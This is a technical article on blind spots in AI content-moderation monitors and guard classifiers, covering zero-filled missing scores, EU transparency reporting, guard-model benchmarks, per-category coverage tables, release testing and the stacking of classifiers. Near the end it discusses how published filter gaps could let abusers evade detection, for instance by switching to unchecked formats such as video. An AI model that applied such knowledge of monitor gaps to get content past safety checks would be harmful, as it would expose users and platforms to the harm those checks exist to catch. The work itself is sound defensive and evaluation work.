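Grafana behaves this way because companies constantly start and shut down servers to match demand, and an alert for every planned shutdown would be a nuisance. But a safety monitor's categories should not come and go with demand, so a team that uses these tools needs stricter settings. AWS suggests treating missing data as a problem for a measurement that should arrive continuously, and as harmless for one that appears only when an error occurs. Category scores should arrive continuously on any platform with steady traffic, because every message should produce one.

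Such settings don't work once code has filled the gap with a zero. Coralogix, another monitoring company, describes this effect for alerts that count errors. If an alert covers a single count, a quiet period gives a real value of 0, so an option to raise the alarm on missing data does nothing. According to Coralogix's *No data state*, choosing that option "reads as coverage you do not have". A mistyped metric name in a Grafana query can lead to "No Data", whereas the misspelt "self_harm" in the invented monitor's mapping produced a 0.

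Tools that detect missing series can also miss a category that never had data. Grafana suggests a query that finds series present in the past 24 hours but not in the past 10 minutes. It would find the self-harm scores that stopped, but not privacy, which has never had a score. As Robust Perception points out, Prometheus has no way to determine which series should exist, so engineers have to write an alert for each one they expect. For a safety monitor, somebody has to supply the full list of ten categories.

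### What the EU asks platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their content moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025.

Platforms use the template to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. They report each figure overall, for measures they took on their own initiative, and for notices from users and from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status for reporting illegal content. Very large platforms also report the figures for each official EU language. The template has no row for recall by category of harm.

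The template does require platforms to report the number of moderation measures by category. Measures that platforms take under their own terms fall into 15 broad categories, including self-harm, privacy violations and harm to elections, and most have several subcategories. A platform therefore has to publish how many posts it acted on for harming elections, but not what share of such posts its software detects. It can add that share voluntarily in the template's free-text field on accuracy, and the Commission encourages platforms to break down their figures further.

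Under the regulation, a platform enters 0 if something could have happened but didn't, such as a government order about animal welfare. It leaves the field blank if the thing could never have happened. For instance, a platform that never restricts payments leaves the rows for payment restrictions blank.

This rule is better than a default zero, but neither example concerns detection. Suppose a platform has no classifier for election misinformation and its moderators removed none during the period. They could have removed some, so under the rule the total for that category is 0. The template also asks how many measures followed purely automated detection. Following the payments example, a blank would be more accurate for that figure, because the software could never have detected anything. Even then, readers could not tell from the total of 0 that nobody was looking for election misinformation.

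Zeros can also come from the sorting rules. The Commission tells platforms to count each measure under only the broad category that fits best, and it places doxing under cyber harassment. If a platform removed a post that published the former manager's home address, the removal would count as cyber violence, and the row for privacy violations could still be 0. The regulation lets platforms add a separate row for doxing, which would keep these cases visible.

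### The first common reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms. The platforms reported these overall figures for their automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
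| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

YouTube reported almost 99% accuracy on users' content, but recall close to zero. The invented monitor's privacy category similarly had 98.5% accuracy and no detections. Trujillo and colleagues single out YouTube's low recall but don't explain it. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, so the figure doesn't prove that its software misses nearly all harmful videos.

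The three figures also contain a clue about how each platform calculated them. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all come from the same set of verdicts, the share of items in that set that were violations is

v = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R·(1/P − 1)).

The numerator is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong verdicts (misses and false alarms) per violation.

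For YouTube's users' content, v is about 1.1%, so software that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 98.9%, the same as YouTube reported. For TikTok, v is about 96%, so its calculation must have included hardly any harmless items. Comparing the two platforms' accuracy is meaningless because the sets of items are so different. Snapchat's figures give a v of about 145%, which is impossible, so they cannot all come from one set of verdicts. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries, which would explain this.

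These problems affect figures that have rows in the template, so outsiders can spot some of them. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Readers can identify the missing languages by checking the official list. But if a platform has never measured its recall for election misinformation, its report has no empty row to show the gap, because the template doesn't include that figure.

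Missing records can also make it look as if a platform took no action. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. For the second half of 2025, the database had no records of measures that X took on its own initiative under its terms. X's report for the same period listed 20.87 million such measures.

### One score for a guard model

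Published comparisons of guard models often lead with a single average. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by their average F1 on three public test sets. The company made the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose own guards are included, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It describes the work as less than a full benchmark.

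The three sets have 7,232 prompts between them:

| Test set | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | generated and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real prompts to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones |

Each set has equal weight, so a prompt in XSTest counts about 11 times as much as one in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis reduced every guard's answer to "safe" or "unsafe" and published no results by category. It also reports recall and the share of safe prompts that each guard allows. Those figures help a team weigh missed harm against blocked harmless messages, but they don't show which harms a guard misses.

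Some of the guards did name categories. NVIDIA advertises 23 safety categories for one of them. Artificial Analysis gave this guard a prompt listing all 23, from violence to "High Risk Gov Decision Making", and asked it to name the ones a message violates. A customer who wants a dashboard row for each category cannot tell from an average F1 how well the guard detects any one of them, or whether the test sets contain a single example of it.

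A missing category can have only a small effect on F1. Suppose a guard has 90% precision and 90% recall, and therefore an F1 of 90%. If it stopped detecting a category that makes up 5% of the harmful prompts, its F1 would fall only to about 87.5%. That drop is similar to the gaps between competing guards in another ranking, so a guard could lose a whole category and move by only a place or two. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85% and 86% across 40 datasets for the company's top four guards, and 82%, 80%, 78% and 76% for guards from Nvidia and Meta.

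The policies that Artificial Analysis used also affect what its scores cover. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote a policy that prohibits nine groups of harm, including violence, hacking and the exposure of private information, and tells the model to treat anything else as safe. The list doesn't include election misinformation or manipulation, so if a test set labels a prompt of either kind as harmful, the model would lose points for following its instructions. For ShieldGemma, the policy covered more than the model's four advertised categories, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this made the model's task broader.

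A team that needs a general filter for chat prompts can still reasonably use the comparison to draw up a shortlist. Artificial Analysis advises developers of high-stakes products, such as medical or child-safety tools, that recall on the harms specific to their field matters more than overall F1, but those developers will have to measure that recall themselves.

### Tests built from a regulator's list

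A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by starting from written safety policies. *GuardSet-X* (2025) builds its test set this way and criticises existing benchmarks for using improvised lists of risks that may not match what organisations need. Starting from policies makes a test more relevant to a company that has to follow them, and makes it easier to notice when a required category has no examples.

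But a match between a test set and a regulator's list shows only which categories the test set covers. Suppose a vendor takes the 15 categories in the EU's template, writes 100 examples for each and finds that its classifier catches at least 90 in every category. The result is strong evidence that the classifier can detect those examples. A platform might then buy the classifier and describe its monitoring as "tested against the EU's categories".

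If the platform's mapping has no entry for elections, its dashboard will still show 0 for election misinformation. The vendor may also have tested English text, while the platform's users post images in Bulgarian. The platform may have raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, or be running a newer version of the model. In each case, the vendor's 90% figure would still be accurate for its test but wouldn't apply to the platform's monitor.

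The platform could test its own monitor by running the same 1,500 examples through it, with the live mapping, thresholds and model version, and counting the flags in each category. The elections row would then show 0 hits out of 100. Even a good result would apply only to harmful messages that resemble the vendor's examples, so the platform would also need examples from its own users, in the languages and formats they use.

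## Recording, testing and closing the gaps

To find the gaps in its monitor, a team should first record "not judged" separately from a low score. It can then list what the monitor covers, test each item and decide which gaps to close.

### Storing "not judged"

For each category, the monitor needs a score that can be empty and a status giving the reason when it is. An empty score alone could mean either a failed check or a detection, even in a library like any-guardrail that never fills gaps with zeros. According to its *Taxonomy* page, a guard that normally returns scores may leave one empty because it couldn't read the model's answer, or because it flagged something but had nothing to score.

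Four statuses cover the cases that the invented monitor meets:

| Status | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| judged | the classifier gave a score or verdict | a number, or empty if it gives only verdicts |
| no label | the classifier has no label for this category and type of input | empty |
| failed | a label exists, but no result arrived | empty |
| not applicable | the harm cannot occur here | empty |

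In the code, the mapping lists all ten categories, with `None` for the four that have no label:

```python
def score_categories(label_scores):
    result = {}
    for category in CATEGORIES:
        label = MAPPING[category]      # stops if the entry is missing
        if label is None:
            result[category] = ("no label", None)
        elif label_scores.get(label) is None:
            result[category] = ("failed", None)
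        else:
            result[category] = ("judged", label_scores[label])
    return result
```

If somebody adds an eleventh category and forgets the mapping, the program now stops. The misspelt "self_harm" is recorded as "failed" on every message instead of as a 0. For images, the code would also have to read OpenAI's list of applied input types and record "no label" wherever the list is empty. OpenAI's sample code for Java similarly stops with a different error message depending on whether the response has no moderation results, lacks them for the input or the output, or lacks the flag.

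Blocking everything the classifier hasn't judged would block every message in the invented monitor, because none of them gets a privacy score. A better rule treats the statuses differently. Failures are usually brief, so when a check fails, the system can hold the message and try again. If 0.5% of checks fail, this delays 5,000 out of one million messages a month, which is tolerable for image uploads but annoying in a live chat.

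Retrying doesn't help when the classifier has no label for a category. The team can then either let the content through unchecked or switch off the feature. Switching off image uploads is reasonable if the service can't detect abuse images. When the missing label is for privacy in a chat assistant, neither choice is good. The team will probably let the messages through, and the most it can do for now is record that it didn't check them for privacy.

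### The coverage table

A coverage table lists what the team knows about each category, with a separate row for each type of input and each language. Languages need their own rows because accuracy can differ widely between them. Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2 on the cases native speakers had written, and it was right on 85.5% of the Chinese cases, 79.5% of the Malay and 40.7% of the Tamil. A single row for "text" would have shown 70.6%, hiding the low Tamil score. Two-thirds of the Tamil cases were harmful, so a rule that flagged everything would have been right more often than LionGuard 2 was.

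These are the invented monitor's rows for English text. The recall figures are attribution recall, with 95% Wilson intervals:

| Category | Label | Match | Test set | Positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate | exact | own examples | 100 | 82% (73–88%) |
| Harassment | harassment | exact | own examples | 100 | 75% (66–82%) |
| Violence | violence | label is broader | own examples | 100 | 88% (80–93%) |
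| Sexual content | sexual | label is narrower | own examples | 100 | 60% (50–69%) |
| Self-harm | self-harm | exact | none | 0 | unknown |
| Illicit advice | illicit | exact | none | 0 | unknown |
| Privacy | none | none | own examples | 15 | 0%, no label |
| Election misinformation | none | none | none | 0 | 0%, no label |
| Manipulation | none | none | none | 0 | 0%, no label |
| Code-interpreter abuse | none | none | none | 0 | 0%, no label |

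The last four rows need no interval, because attribution recall without a label is exactly 0 whether or not anyone tests it.

Suppose the assistant also accepts Malay text and images, and the classifier checks images only for violence, self-harm and sexual content, as OpenAI's does. The team hasn't tested the classifier on Malay text or images. The full table then has 30 rows, of which 4 have a measured recall, 11 have a label but no test, and 15 have no label. Each row should also record the model version, the threshold and the test date, because changing the model version or threshold can make the recall figure out of date.

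The empty cells are useful, so the team should leave them visible. ROOST did this in Coop, which by default shows a model card (a standard description of a model's tests and limits) for every outside classifier it connects to. If the vendor has published nothing, customers see empty fields.

### Testing at every release

A coverage table goes out of date unless the team keeps testing it. Before each release, the team should send known harmful examples of every category through the whole pipeline, with the live mapping, thresholds and model version, tagging the examples to keep them out of the monthly totals. If the table lists a category as covered and none of its examples triggers a flag for that category, the release fails.

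This simple rule catches a misspelt label, a label that the vendor has renamed and a guardrail that never ran. If the monitor's recall for a category is r and the test has n independent examples, the chance of no flags at all is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If a classifier has 50% recall on a category, the chance that it misses all 20 examples is about one in a million, so a rule that stops a release when all 20 are missed will almost never do so by mistake. But with 10% recall, the chance is only 12%, so a very weak category would pass 88% of the time.

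A second check compares each example's result with the previous release. Suppose ten harassment examples change from caught to missed and none changes the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, this would happen about 1 time in 1,000, so the team should look for a cause. This check would easily detect the earlier example of an update in which the vendor squared all the scores.

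The tests also need harmless examples, because otherwise a team could pass by setting every threshold to zero. Tan and colleagues asked their native speakers for harmless requests that contain dangerous keywords, as well as harmful ones with substituted letters or role-play. The speakers then ran each case on the live model and, when it failed, noted which category it had flagged. That note shows whether the model missed the harm or put it in the wrong category.

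The tests should also run on a schedule, because a vendor can update its model between the team's releases. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* recommends testing regularly to find gaps and reassessing risk whenever high-risk features change.

### Harms that are hard to test

Most teams cannot lawfully keep child abuse images as test examples, so they can only send a harmless image to check that the classifier responds and measure precision from their reviewers' decisions. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a service that avoids storing the material during live checks by converting each file into a list of numbers, deleting the original and classifying the numbers. This protects the vendor but gives customers no test examples.

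The best solution would be for an independent body with legal access to the material to test every vendor's classifier on the same images. According to ROOST, OpenAI's model card calls for shared benchmarks of this kind, and ROOST has started its own research into how accurate the detection tools are. For now, this objection has no adequate answer, because a platform has to rely on recall figures from the company that built the classifier, measured on images that may be unlike those the platform's users upload.

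Rare harms are legal to test, but examples are scarce. The 15 privacy violations are enough to reveal a missing label but too few to measure recall accurately. Templates can produce more examples. To train an earlier version of its moderation model, OpenAI filled sentence templates with the names of demographic groups to make hateful examples, and with random objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the model's AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

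The same method would work for privacy tests. One version of a request could ask for a former manager's home address and another for a restaurant's address. Variants of one request add little independent evidence, though, so the team should also include every real violation that users report. Nothing on this list solves the problem of harms that haven't happened yet, because tests for them cover only what the team has imagined.

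### Ways to close a gap

The options differ in cost and in what they leave uncovered:

| Option | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist classifier | approval, separate requests, trained reviewers | usually covers one harm |
| Second general guard | computing, false alarms | may lack the same labels |
| Policy-conditioned classifier | heavy computing, tests for each policy | may not recognise the harm |
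| Model trained on local data | labelled examples, retraining | weak where data is scarce |
| Human review | staff time, distress | covers few messages |
| Removing the category | almost none | nobody looks for the harm |

A specialist classifier is the obvious choice for child abuse images. OpenAI's child-safety guide says that its general moderation service is no substitute for dedicated detection. The guide also recommends hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. OpenAI's new image classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. ROOST says the classifier is free, but organisations must apply and show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children.

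Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the early results. OpenAI estimates that on user uploads the classifier would flag 48% fewer images for review than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers at one early partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two partners' figures measure different things, so another company can't use either to predict how many of its own flags will be correct.

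Specialist tools exist for privacy too, and any-guardrail has a category for guards that detect personal data. But these tools look for data already in the text. In the message about the former manager, the user asks the assistant to find an address. The message doesn't contain one, so such a tool could easily miss the request.

A second general guard can cover several gaps at once. Llama Guard 4 has labels for privacy, elections and code-interpreter abuse, so adding it would leave only manipulation without a label. The team would still have to test all three labels, especially the one for code-interpreter abuse, which misfired in LatchBio's biology test.

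### How false alarms add up

Every classifier that a team adds also flags some harmless messages. If k classifiers wrongly flag shares f₁ to f_k of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_k).

Suppose the team adds one classifier for each of the four gaps, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, F is 3.9%, or about 39,000 harmless messages flagged in a month of one million. The dashboard currently shows 10,000 flags a month in total. If the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, F is lower, but not below the highest single rate, which is 1% here.

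Most of the new flags would be wrong. If 50 of the million messages are privacy violations, and the new privacy classifier catches 45 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, fewer than 1 in 200 of its flags are correct. For half to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.0045%. A team may therefore prefer to use the new scores to estimate totals and send only the highest-scoring messages to reviewers.

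Using two classifiers for the same harm can raise recall considerably. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which prompts designed to produce forbidden images yielded 685 that broke the rules. A check of the finished image caught 87.3% of them, a check of the prompt caught 77.2%, and at least one of the two caught 96.1%. The combined figure would have been 97.1% if the checks had made mistakes independently, so they mostly missed different images.

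This is probably because one check reads the request and the other examines the picture. Two guards that read the same text would probably share more mistakes, so combining them would help less. The system card gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests OpenAI blocked to catch the extra images.

### Written policies and computing costs

A policy-conditioned classifier could cover all four gaps, but it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard explains how the company limits the computing power that a similar internal model uses. Smaller, faster classifiers choose which content the model assesses, and the model sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait.

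The first method could recreate the gap. Suppose the invented monitor used its existing classifier to choose messages for a privacy check. Only 6 of the 20 privacy violations also contained a threat or an insult, so the other 14 would never reach the new model. Even if the new model caught 90% of the violations it received, overall recall for privacy would be 27%. For this method to work, the first classifier must have high recall for the category being checked.

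Running the model in the background suits a monitor that reports harm rather than blocking it. A team that can't check every message could check a random 1%. If requests for home addresses rose from 50 a month to 5,000, the expected number in the sample would rise from 0.5 to 50. The team would notice the increase but would miss nearly all of the individual requests.

### Training on local data

A team with unusual users or languages may do better with its own model. Tan and colleagues trained the same small classifier on different sets of text:

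| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Singaporean comments | 80.3% |
| Public English datasets | 45.3% |
| Both | 81.5% |

Most of the benchmarks contain Singaporean text, which favours the local data. But a Singaporean government agency needs a model that works on this kind of text, so the comparison is fair for that purpose.

LionGuard 2 uses OpenAI's embedding of each message, so only a small classifier on top had to be trained. That took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on an expensive graphics chip. The tuned Llama Guard was four points better on the Singlish messages in RabakBench and slightly worse on the team's own test set.

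Collecting the data took more work. The final training set had 26,207 texts. To avoid labelling them all by hand, Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators, chose the three models whose labels best matched the annotators', and kept only texts that all three labelled the same way. A team could label privacy violations this way, but it would first need to collect enough real messages to include some violations.

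Machine translation didn't make up for missing training data. A version trained only on Singlish had an F1 of 50.9% on RabakBench's Tamil messages, and adding translated Malay and Tamil text reduced this to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model lost some of the toxicity or misunderstood the context. They also note that any update to OpenAI's embeddings may require retraining, so a team that trains its own classifier can still depend on a vendor.

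### Reviewing by hand or dropping the category

Human reviewers can look for harms that no classifier label covers. At 30 seconds per message, one reviewer can read 1,000 random messages in a little over eight hours. If the reviewer finds no privacy violations and overlooks none, there could still be up to about 3,000 in a month of one million messages. Such a review can rule out a very common harm, but it can't replace a classifier. OpenAI's child-safety guide advises organisations to pay for training, support and a well-being programme for people who review abuse material.

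Removing a category from the monitor's taxonomy is the easiest option, and it is better than showing a false zero. The coverage table should keep the category's row, mark it "not monitored" and give the reason, so that a later team doesn't assume the harm was impossible. A platform that has to report on a category under the Digital Services Act cannot remove it from the template, but it can explain in the text that it doesn't use software to detect that category.

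A reasonable plan for the invented monitor would be to run a policy-conditioned classifier in the background for privacy, election misinformation and manipulation, and to try a second guard for code-interpreter abuse. The easiest improvement would be to test the current classifier on self-harm and illicit advice, because it already has labels for both.

### Whether to publish the gaps

Companies have reasons to keep a coverage table private. Rodriguez and colleagues identify the fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to openness about child-safety classifiers. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers" in which nobody wants to publish first because evaluation is difficult and the law restricts the material. OpenAI's release, for example, revealed its classifier's weakness on images of Black children, while critics have no comparable figure for competitors that published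 nothing.

Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that without published results nobody can tell whether one system is better than another. They also point out that greater openness about racial bias in other kinds of image recognition reduced that bias. This is a strong argument for publishing in general, but the first company to publish could still be sued. A rule that required every vendor to publish recall by category would at least spread the criticism evenly.

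Publishing gaps may also help abusers. Someone who reads OpenAI's statement that its classifier is untested on video could decide to post videos instead of images. But people can find many gaps by trial and error, and vendors' documentation already lists which labels don't support images. Keeping those gaps secret mostly leaves customers uninformed. The platform can also add other tools for video, such as Hive's classifier, which accepts video, and hash matching, which can find known videos.

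The reply is weaker when a gap is severe, easy to exploit and can't be closed soon. For instance, an exact list of phrases that pass a self-harm filter would help abusers far more than it would help other platforms. The team could then publish the category and its recall but give the failing examples only to the vendor and auditors. Even the recall figure might attract some abuse, and no one has published a measurement of how often that happens.
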